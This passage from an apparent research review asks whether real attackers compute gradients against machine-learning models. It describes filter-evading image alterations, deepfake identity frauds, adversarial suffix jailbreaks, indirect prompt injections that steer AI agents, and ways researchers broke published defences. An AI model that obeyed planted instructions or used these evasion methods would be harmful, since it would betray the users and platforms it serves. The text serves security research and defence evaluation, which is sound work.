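A larger sample of real attacks comes from sexually explicit advertisements on two Chinese sites, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Both ban explicit images, so advertisers alter their pictures to get past automatic filters. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from the two sites between March and August 2018 and built a tool, Malèna, to find the altered ones.

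Malèna first looks for text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to include a way to respond. It then locates each person in the image and checks that region separately for explicit content, which reduces the effect of alterations elsewhere. Finally, it submits the image to four filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps it only if at least one fails to flag it. The team found 4,353 such images.

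| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlaid images | 46 | 1.0% |

More than a third of the images got past all four filters. That share overstates how well such tricks work, since Malèna kept only images that had already beaten at least one filter. But in a separate experiment the team altered 250 ordinary explicit pictures and confirmed that simple changes could make them much harder to detect. Turning a picture by 45 degrees often hid it from the Google and Yahoo filters, though turning it by 90 degrees made little difference. Green pictures were harder to detect than red ones, probably because the filters relied partly on skin colour.

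Advertisers can discover such weaknesses by trial and error, and there are signs that they did. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture, altered with noise, blurring, covering, transparency and colour changes. The advertisers could also tolerate failures. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved by the end of August, but in one case 251 accounts had posted the same image 4,171 times.

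To look for images made with gradients, Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered but still got past all four filters. They found none. To check whether Malèna was missing such pictures, they used a strong gradient attack to make 200 of them against Yahoo's filter. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably using a fixed set of tricks instead of gradients.

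This evidence is stronger than the phishing study's in two ways. The team tested part of their search on known gradient attacks, which Apruzzese and colleagues did not do. Yahoo had also published its model in 2017, so advertisers could have computed its gradients and used it as a surrogate for the platforms' own filters, but they apparently did not.

A rough calculation shows how much the result could rule out. Suppose the 4,353 images were a random sample of altered advertisements, and the search would have recognised a fraction *s* of the gradient-made ones. Finding none would then put their true share, at 95% confidence, below about

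3 / (4,353 · s).

If *s* is 0.98, as in the test of Malèna, the limit is 0.07%. Even if the search would have recognised only one in twenty (*s* = 0.05), the limit is about 1.4%.

The true value of *s* is probably well below 0.98, because the test covered only Malèna's part of the search. The team then required a picture to look nearly unaltered and to fool all four filters. A picture prepared against one filter might well have failed against the others. An advertiser using gradients also had no reason to keep the changes invisible, since these advertisements only had to remain attractive. Large enough changes would have looked like added noise, which was the most common alteration in the collection.

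Three campaigns also produced 2,458 of the images, more than half, so the sample represents far fewer advertisers than images. The results may be specific to China's strict censorship, since a smaller search of Twitter found only six such pictures among 80,000. The study shows fairly convincingly that invisible changes made with gradients were rare in these advertisements, but it can't rule out that a few advertisers used gradients more crudely.

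### Frauds and security exercises

The most costly attack on a model in these records is a fraud against the Shanghai tax office. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people began it in 2018 and collected $77 million. They obtained high-quality photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to turn the photographs into videos of moving faces. They then used a modified phone to feed the videos to the tax office's face-recognition service as if they were coming from the phone's camera. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how passing this check let them impersonate their victims in the tax system and send invoices to supposed clients of a shell company.

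AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example, but that is questionable under the definition used in image research. The face in the video belonged to the person the fraudsters were impersonating, so the service arguably identified it correctly. The service failed by accepting a video as a live person. Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as closer to brute force, since the app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts. None of these accounts mentions gradients.

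MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the collection that includes the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases, describes a second, similar fraud, in which a man used stolen identities to apply for unemployment benefits in California. He obtained fake driving licences with photographs of himself in various wigs, then sent them to the identity-checking company ID.me along with a selfie. Its system correctly matched the selfie to the photograph on the licence, since both showed the same man, and some of the claims went ahead.

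The table compares these frauds with attacks by researchers and by red teams. Kaspersky's exercise, described earlier, is included for comparison.

| Attack | Who carried it out | Method | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Criminals | Deepfake videos in place of the camera | None reported |
| ID.me | Criminal | Wigs and forged licences | No |
| Cylance antivirus | Security researchers | Text from trusted programs added to malware | None reported |
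| Image model built on a public one | Red team | Automated changes, guided by queries | None reported |
| Model stolen from a company's network | Red team | Inputs prepared offline on the stolen model | Probably |
| Commercial face identification | Red team | Printed pattern, prepared on a surrogate | Probably |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Company researchers | Files prepared on a surrogate | Yes |

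In this selection, everyone who used gradients, or probably did, was a researcher or worked for a red team. MITRE's own staff carried out the attack on face identification as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. The red team that stole a model got into the company's network with a valid account, then found and copied the model and its training data. This shows that an intruder can get from a break-in to a white-box attack, but has to do a lot before gradients become useful.

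In the Cylance case, the researchers had the product on their own computer. They worked out how it recognised trusted software, copied pieces of text from that software into malicious files, and found that Cylance then judged the files harmless. An attacker with access to a model will therefore not necessarily compute its gradients if examining the product reveals an easier method.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reached a similar result in its review of eight supposedly real-world attacks. The tax fraud was the only clear case of criminals evading a model. The review excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, which should have made gradient attacks easier to find among the rest. But eight cases are very few, and some of the attacks aimed to copy a system rather than evade it.

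More recent entries follow the same pattern. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, December 2025) describes a new case from the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. The team used widely available face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass identity checks in a test environment, much as the Shanghai fraudsters had done seven years earlier.

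In other recent incidents, attackers used AI to deceive people. MITRE's page on deepfake phishing, added in April 2026, cites ten entries from the AI Incident Database. In one, the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million after criminals used a deepfake of its chief financial officer. An increase in AI-related fraud is therefore not evidence that criminals are attacking models more often, with or without gradients.

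### Artists and hobbyists who use gradients

People outside research have used gradients against other people's models, though the clearest examples do not involve crime. One is Glaze, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023 for artists who do not want image generators to imitate their style. It makes small changes to a picture so that a generator's encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, represents the picture as if it were in a different style.

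In simplified form, Glaze looks for the change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖²,

while keeping the change hard to see. Here *x* is the artist's picture, *x*′ is a version of it in another style, and *E* is the encoder. The program follows the gradient of this expression, which it can compute because suitable encoders are public. Someone who trains a generator on the altered pictures should then get a poor imitation of the artist's style.

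Nightshade, which the same group released in 2024, uses a similar method to damage a generator's training. It might alter a picture of a dog so that the encoder represents it as a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures may start to produce cats when asked for dogs. Many artists have used the two tools, though their reliability against a determined developer is disputed.

These artists are counterexamples to the slogan only if they count as attackers. Their software computes gradients to make other people's models fail, which fits the technical meaning of an attack. But they alter their own work to affect how a model learns, not to get anything malicious past a detector, so they do not disprove the narrower claim that criminals evade detectors without gradients.

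They do weaken one explanation for that claim, that gradient methods are too difficult for most people. An artist can use Glaze without knowing what a gradient is, and someone could package gradient attacks for criminals in the same way if criminals had a strong enough reason to use them.

The people who released code for attacking Apple's NeuralHash in 2021 are a closer match, because they used gradients against a model meant to detect prohibited images. But they published their results, and Apple had not yet deployed the detection system.

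### How much the missing cases prove

None of the criminal cases above is known to have involved gradients, but there are reasons to doubt that investigators would usually notice and report gradient attacks.

A company may not notice when an attacker's file or image evades its model. If it does notice, it has little reason to investigate how the attacker made the file or image, since blocking it and retraining the model may be enough. Publishing the details could also embarrass the company and help other attackers. But red teams and researchers often publish their methods. This difference alone would make gradient attacks seem more confined to researchers than they are.

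The Malèna sample contains only images that Malèna detected, so, like the phishing study's sample, it over-represents attacks that at least partly failed. A careful attacker who used gradients to evade one valuable target would be unlikely to appear in either sample.

Despite these gaps, the two studies are fairly good evidence that gradient attacks are rare in high-volume abuse of the kinds studied. If such attacks were common in mass phishing or illicit advertising, the studies would probably have turned up some suspicious cases. Criminals in these areas also have cheap methods that work well enough, which is a plausible reason for them to rarely use gradients. The evidence is much weaker for targeted attacks, where a single success may be worth a lot of preparation and the attacker has good reason to hide the method.

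### What forensic methods could establish

Apruzzese and colleagues remark that the only way to be certain how someone made an evasive page would be to ask them. Investigators could sometimes establish this without asking, at least when the attacker did use gradients.

Suppose an investigator has an altered image, the original, and a model that the attacker may have used. Subtracting the original from the altered image gives the attacker's change to each pixel value. The investigator can then compute the model's gradient at the original image and count how often the change and the gradient have the same sign. If the two are unrelated, their signs should match for about half of the pixel values. If the attacker used the fast gradient sign method, they should match for almost all of them.

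With *n* independent values, chance alone would make the share of matching signs vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

1 / (2√n).

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528 and the standard deviation is about 0.13 percentage points, so agreement on just 51% of the values would be almost eight standard deviations above chance. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, which would make the test less sensitive in practice, but a strong match could still be convincing.

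A match would not prove that the attacker had computed the gradient, because someone who estimated it through queries would also produce changes that agree with it more often than chance. Even blurring a logo may agree slightly with the gradient if the blur makes the detector less accurate. An investigator would need to compare the suspicious image with ordinary edits and check the service's logs for the many similar queries that an estimate normally requires. If there were no such queries, the attacker more likely had a copy of the model or a good surrogate.

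Failing to find a match would prove much less. The attacker may have used a surrogate that the investigator does not have, or taken many steps whose combined direction no longer resembles the first gradient. Compressing the image can also erase part of the pattern. Often there is no original to compare with, because the phisher designed the page from scratch.

Apruzzese and colleagues cite two early papers on related problems, one on tracing the source of poisoned training data and the other on protecting a model after a copy has leaked. Leaks are a promising case for forensic work because the company knows which model the attacker may have. It could keep every version it has deployed and test suspicious inputs against each one. If an input fooled the leaked version much more reliably than versions trained separately, that would suggest someone had prepared it on the leaked copy.

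The most direct evidence would come from the attacker's own computer. Attack code, a surrogate model and a series of partly altered files would show how the attacker worked, even if the final image did not. To estimate how common gradient attacks are, investigators would need to look for this material routinely and report every result, including when they found none.

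## Gradient attacks and language models

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote about classifiers and detectors, just as chatbots were coming into wide use. Anyone can type an input into a chatbot and read its whole reply, which is more than most detectors reveal. Attackers also don't need to make changes too small to notice, because ordinary language can make a model misbehave.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that an AI agent working for someone else will read and obey them. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Unlike a jailbreaker, who sees every reply, this attacker may never learn whether any agent read the instructions, but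 they can often practise first on their own account with the same assistant.

The earlier definition of an adversarial example does not fit these attacks, since a reply has no single true label and the attacker has no budget ε. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, instead describe the attacker as choosing a text *a* that makes a desired reply *y* as likely as possible:

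maximise P_θ(y | x, a).

Here *x* is everything else the model reads, such as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Written like this, the problem resembles the one for images, and researchers first tried to solve it the same way.

### Why gradients are harder to use on text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers, but cannot simply follow it as in an attack on images, where pixel values can be changed slightly. A small change to a token's embedding almost never produces the embedding of another token.

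The gradient can still suggest which token to try next. If *a* is the current token, *b* a possible replacement, and *e* their embeddings, the estimated change in the loss is

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L.

This approximation treats the gradient as constant between the two tokens, which may be far apart. Suppose an embedding were a single number *e* and the attacker wanted to reduce the loss (*e* − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. One candidate is at 0.5 and another at 3. From the gradient, the attacker would estimate that switching to the first changes the loss by −1 and switching to the second changes it by −6, so the second looks far better. In fact, the first lowers the loss by 0.75 and the second raises it by 3.

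The attacker therefore has to test the suggestions by running the model on them. Greedy coordinate gradient, the method the Gmail team adapted for files, does this repeatedly and keeps the best replacement each time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original version took 500 rounds of 512 tests, or 256,000 tests, to produce 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round has 640,000 possible single replacements, so the attacker tests fewer than 0.1% of them. The gradient helps only if its suggestions are better than a random selection.

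### Does the gradient beat other kinds of search?

Hofer and colleagues tested whether the gradient helps the attacker. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, bank transfers, travel bookings and messages, and software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. In two of the four areas, they ran the gradient method against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and then ran it again with randomly chosen tokens in place of the gradient's suggestions. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradient gave no visible advantage on this model. Only the source of the suggestions changed between the two versions, a controlled comparison that the argument about classifiers mostly lacks.

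They also compared the gradient method with a search that needs no access to the target's parameters. One language model writes candidate texts, another scores the agent's responses, and the search keeps the best candidates to improve. The table gives success rates against Qwen3-4B over 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Method | Text written for one task | Text meant to work on many tasks |
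|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Search, with GPT-5 writing | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Search, with GPT-5-mini writing | 36.6% | 10.7% |

The search with GPT-5 was also faster than the gradient method. A run took about 0.6 hours instead of 1.5 for a single task, and 2.4 hours instead of 21.9 for many tasks. But the search's advantage depends on which model writes the text. As the last row shows, the search with GPT-5-mini did worse than the gradient method at producing a text for many tasks. Models trained for safety also sometimes refused to help, and a few produced texts that warned the target about the attack.

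Nasr and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, though their tests provide less evidence about gradients. Nasr had also led the Gmail study, and the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and gave them plenty of computing power.

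| Type of attack | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | 1 | 96% success |
| Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks | 4 | 98% on the same defence, 100% on two others; on the fourth, the attacker's task replaced the user's with over 80% accuracy |
| Search by a language model | 8 | About 90% or more on six, 71% on one, and 76% on one, rising to 95% with knowledge of the defence |
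| People in a contest | Several | At least one person beat every challenge |

The success rates for search depend on the model behind the defence. Most of those in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

This study ran the gradient attack against only one defence, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. Hofer and colleagues cite the study as finding that gradient methods were the least effective, but a test on one defence cannot support that. Nasr and colleagues do call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly, but they are judging from experience.

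The study is much better evidence that attackers can manage without gradients. Successful searches were typically quick, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. For the defence in the table's 76% entry, a description of how it worked helped the attack most. The attacking model could use the description to write a text that behaved differently under inspection. An attacker could get the same information from the paper that proposed the defence.

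People did better still. More than 500 took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, so it exaggerates the difference. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

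For images, by contrast, simple gradient methods had broken defences far more reliably than any person could, which is one reason researchers expected the same approach to work on text.

### Transfer from open models to commercial ones

The best-known result in favour of gradient attacks is from 2023, when Zou and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient on open-weight models to find strings of tokens that led the models to answer harmful requests. The strings were usually nonsensical to humans, and some also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This seemed to show that an attacker could download a model, compute an attack on it and use that attack against almost any chatbot.

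Later work found this transfer much less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure with the three groups of source models whose strings had transferred best, and tested the new strings on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much each string raised the share of harmful replies, since a model may answer some harmful requests without any attack. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Among the open models, the strings sometimes transferred to those fine-tuned only on examples of good replies. They largely failed on models also trained on people's preferences between replies, with an average increase of zero for three of these models.

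More surprisingly, having the target's own gradients did not always help. Strings computed directly on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Strings also did not transfer reliably between that version and the 7-billion-parameter one. Meade and colleagues conclude that this method does not reliably find transferable strings, but they do not claim that none exist. They also put little weight on the results for commercial models, because their owners may have blocked known attacks or added filters that outsiders cannot see.

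*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings sometimes transfer, both within and between models, depending on the target, the request and the particular string. Strings computed on Llama 3.2, which has stronger safety training than Qwen, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's strings did to Llama. Transfer from a better-protected model to a weaker one is less useful to an attacker, whose target is likely to be better protected than the models available for practice.

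For agents, Hofer and colleagues took the texts that the gradient method had produced on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using only cases where the attack had worked on the original model. The attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This experiment used one very small source model. An attacker could start from a much larger open-weight model, or compute a text that works on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did. The commercial targets are also more than a year old now. Hofer and colleagues cite newer attacks that use local search or reinforcement learning instead of gradients and reportedly transfer to commercial models. On present evidence, a text computed with gradients on one family of models is a poor way to attack another family, but it may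 work against a product built on a model related to the source model.

### Microsoft's red team

Professional testers of commercial AI products also support the claim that attackers need no gradients. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The second of their eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

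They give three reasons. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Simple methods often work as well or better. And the model is usually one part of a larger system, so the most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several parts. In one operation, the team used handwritten instructions to learn about a system's internal functions, which they could not have discovered from the model's gradients. They then wrote instructions that made the system run those functions and leak private data.

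Their main example is a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed the request, but often complied when they put the same kind of request in an image as visible text. The developers' safety training had evidently covered typed text better than text in images. The team didn't need gradients for this attack, though researchers can also attack such a model by using gradients to make tiny changes to an image's pixels, as in the transfer experiments described earlier.

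Bullwinkel and colleagues report one team's experience and do not compare the success rates of gradient methods and simple ones. A red team with a deadline has good reason to try the simple methods first and stop when one works. The lesson is also not wholly independent of the original argument, because they cite Apruzzese and colleagues' 100 phishing pages in support. They say those pages evaded the detector, but the detector had given them uncertain scores.

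They also observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computed strings, despite the attention researchers have paid to the latter. They give no counts, but one would expect this pattern if handmade jailbreaks are easier to write, understand and adapt.

### Instructions planted for AI systems

In 2026, several security teams searched the public web for planted instructions. None of the reports described below identifies a text that someone had optimized against a model.

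In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and 99% simply told the model to drop its current task and do something else. Many of the people responsible were not attackers in the usual sense. More than 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, about 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI system, and only 13 to extract secrets.

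The instructions also rarely worked. The team ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

Google searched the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and reported in April that most of what it found looked like pranks, experiments or attempts to promote a business. It saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects their scale and sophistication to grow.

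Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found more variety in its own monitoring data, counting 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. Even so, 85.2% of the cases relied on what it calls social engineering, such as pretending to have special authority or presenting the request as a routine check. Another 1.8% contained "garbled text", the company's term for odd punctuation and broken phrasing, which someone can easily produce by hand, without a gradient attack, to get past a keyword filter.

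One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Its author seems to have tried many known tricks at once in the hope that one would work, as an attacker without feedback might reasonably do. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement checker.

Some of these attacks show signs of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated sites and took this to suggest shared tools. One widely distributed text appeared to be a test, perhaps to find out which AI systems were vulnerable before a more serious attack. Google also found a promotional text that an automated marketing program seemed to have written. In August, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect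 Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. Reusing templates, generating text automatically and testing for weaknesses are steps towards optimisation, but none of them requires a gradient.

The teams' search methods limit what we can conclude from the lack of computed attacks. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, and Google also began with common ones. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists four trigger phrases, all in plain English. A computed text need not contain any of these. Khodayari and colleagues considered flagging improbable sequences of words, which would have found nonsensical strings more reliably, but this was impractical for so many pages. The recognition rate *s* in the earlier calculation about altered advertisements may be close to zero for such strings, so we can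 infer very little about how many exist from finding none.

Attacks that a language model has improved through repeated testing would be even harder to identify. They read like ordinary prose, and the best ones in Hofer and colleagues' experiment looked like the bills and system notices that an agent expects to see. An investigator could not tell from the text alone whether a person had written one in five minutes or a program had tried hundreds of versions. The searches also covered public web pages and mostly left out social media and private messages, but criminals do send prompt injections by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

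### How the four claims fare

The claim that attackers *need not* compute gradients is much stronger for text than for the classifiers in earlier sections. Against those classifiers, attackers without the gradient often needed more queries or succeeded less often. Against language models, random suggestions worked as well as suggestions based on the gradient in the one direct test, and both people and other models found working attacks by writing sentences. The main exception is models that accept images, where gradients regain their usual advantage because pixels can change by small amounts.

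Capable open-weight models weaken the claim that attackers *cannot* compute gradients, since a company may build its assistant on one of them. The results within the Qwen family suggest that some attacks would carry over even if the company had fine-tuned the model. The claim still holds for models that companies keep on their own servers. More people can now compute the gradients of a capable language model, but they have less reason to, because attacks transfer poorly between model families, which makes a surrogate less useful than it often is for images.

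Whether attackers compute gradients is still not much clearer. The planted instructions that investigators have found are simple, and the popular jailbreaks seem to be handmade. Both observations fit the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, but the searches were poorly suited to finding anything else.

Relying on gradient attacks can still lead research to misjudge the threat, but it may understate the threat, whereas critics usually worry that it overstates it. If gradient attacks on text are weak, a defence that withstands them may look safer than it is. Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, had originally missed almost no attacks in tests that included greedy coordinate gradient, but reinforcement learning then got past it in every case. Laboratory success rates above 90% also don't describe current conditions on the web, where the instructions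 agents meet are mostly crude and, in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models usually ignored them.

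## The case for testing with gradient access anyway

Many researchers accept that few attackers can compute a production model's gradients, but still want every defence tested against an attacker who can. They argue that relying on secrets is dangerous, that tests should cover the worst case, and that defences tested only against weak attacks have a poor record. These arguments don't depend on anyone having seen a criminal use gradients.

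### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, provided the key remains secret. Security engineers now apply this principle well beyond ciphers, and call its opposite "security through obscurity". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) extend it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that anyone who tests a defence should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of its inner workings.

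They make an exception for small secrets that resemble keys. The defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the one the system returns and recover the vector.

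By these criteria a model's parameters are a poor secret. Replacing them means retraining the model, and some old attacks may still work afterwards, as about a third did in the Gmail experiment. Attackers can also learn a good deal about the model from its answers and build a surrogate. But the parameters are not the design of the defence, so someone can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and still think it fair to test against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works but can only send queries.

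Apruzzese and colleagues' reviewer distinguished defences that withstand query-only attackers from defences that work only while attackers don't know what the defender is doing. The distinction matters because the two fail differently. Suppose one company trains its image filter to resist altered pictures and keeps the parameters on its server. An attacker who reads a full account of the training method still has to find a picture that works. Another company relies on shrinking each picture in an unusual, secret way. An employee's careless remark could reveal the method, making the defence useless against everyone who learned of it.

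Researchers can tell the two kinds apart by giving a query-only attacker a complete description of the defence. In the language-model experiments described earlier, such a description made one defence easier to break. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns that defences that work only in black-box settings might rest on obscurity. A defence that still holds when the attacker has its full description does not depend on keeping its design secret.

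Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers ignore the effort and risk involved in learning about a defence. For example, attackers may set off a query monitor because they have to guess its settings. Those settings seem a reasonable secret even by Carlini and colleagues' criteria, because a company can change them in seconds and attackers risk detection each time they probe for them.

### What a worst-case test guarantees

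The mathematical argument concerns robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Let S(*x*) be the set of allowed versions of an input *x*, such as all images within the budget ε, and let *y* be the true label. The worst-case robust accuracy is

R* = Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ].

Now take any attack A that picks one allowed version, A(*x*). The robust accuracy under that attack is

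R_A = Pr[ f(A(x)) = y ],

and it follows that

R* ≤ R_A.

If the model is right about every allowed version of an input, it must be right about the one the attacker chose, however the attacker chose it. The inequality therefore covers attacks based on gradients, queries, surrogates or guesswork. A defender who knew that R* was 80% could promise at least 80% accuracy against all of them, without predicting which one attackers would use.

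Hardly anyone can calculate R*, because there are too many allowed images to check. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by as many as 8 of the 255 steps, there are up to 17 options per value and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images. Researchers therefore run a gradient attack and report the accuracy that remains. But a gradient attack is just one A, so its result is an upper limit on R*, whereas a guarantee requires a lower limit. A few defences have a mathematical proof of a lower limit, but for the rest the only evidence is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

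Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images, and a random search fools it on 30, including 10 that the gradient attack missed. The measured robust accuracies are 60% and 70%, but an attacker who tries both methods succeeds on 50 images, so R* is at most 50%. Eykholt and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept 51.59% accuracy under projected gradient descent, which is likewise only an upper limit on its R*.

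Carlini and colleagues state that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. This holds for the best possible attacks, because an attacker who has the parameters can also run any query attack. But a query attack sometimes succeeds where a particular gradient method fails, so a careful tester runs several different attacks and counts an input as safe only if all of them fail.

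### When attackers make other changes

The inequality also does not cover inputs outside S. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes is unrealistic, and that passing such a test does not show a model would withstand real attackers. They defend the test as a minimum, arguing that a model that cannot withstand small changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions too.

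*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) allows a check on both statements. The study tested two attacks on a detector that turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The experiment updated the detector's training monthly to keep up with new malware. The white-box attacker used projected gradient descent to change each pixel slightly. The black-box attacker used MalGuise, a published method that edits the program itself. MalGuise reroutes some of the program's internal calls through a new section padded with instructions that do nothing, so the program should still work. It uses the detector's score to decide which calls to reroute.

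The team trained versions of the detector on examples from each attack and tested every version against both. The table gives averages over five months and three false-alarm settings. For each size of gradient change used in training, it includes the version that best withstood the stronger gradient attack.

| Extra training | Gradient attack succeeds (up to 8/255) | MalGuise succeeds | Malware caught when not altered |
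|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Gradient examples, up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Gradient examples, up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise examples, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise examples, recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on the larger gradient-based changes greatly reduced the success of the gradient attack but made little difference to MalGuise, whose success rate fell from 12.9% to 10.2%, well within the variation between months. Training on MalGuise examples gave no protection against the gradient attack. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat.

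Their results don't contradict the inequality, because the two attackers chose from different sets of changes. The gradient attack makes small changes to pixels across the whole image, and the result may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise leaves most of the program unchanged but can make large changes in a few places. The results do count against "almost certainly", since the ordinary detector failed every time under the gradient attack but only 13% of the time under the realistic one.

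There are three reasons to be cautious about that 13%. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time when the team ran it against a different detector, so this detector may be unusually hard for it. The low starting rate also left little room for gradient training to help. Finally, to compare the nine versions of the detector fairly, the team attacked only malware that all nine had caught, which left 54 programs in one month at the strictest setting.

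A more basic limitation is that the study varied the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes together. To find out how much knowledge helps, researchers would have to give an attacker the model's parameters but allow only MalGuise's edits. Nasr and colleagues did something like this with Gmail's file-type model, using gradients to choose among changes that left the file working. Such a test still assumes a worst-case attacker but only allows changes a criminal could make.

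### Obfuscated gradients

The best evidence for strict tests comes from defences that failed them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all proposed as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

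Some of these defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's score then rises by 2 for every unit of brightness. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The exact gradient is therefore zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But moving the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, raises the score by 0.2, so the weakness is still there.

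Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the defence as normal but leaving the awkward step out when they computed the gradient. If *g* is that step and *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, this gives the attacker a slope of 2 instead of 0. The estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough.

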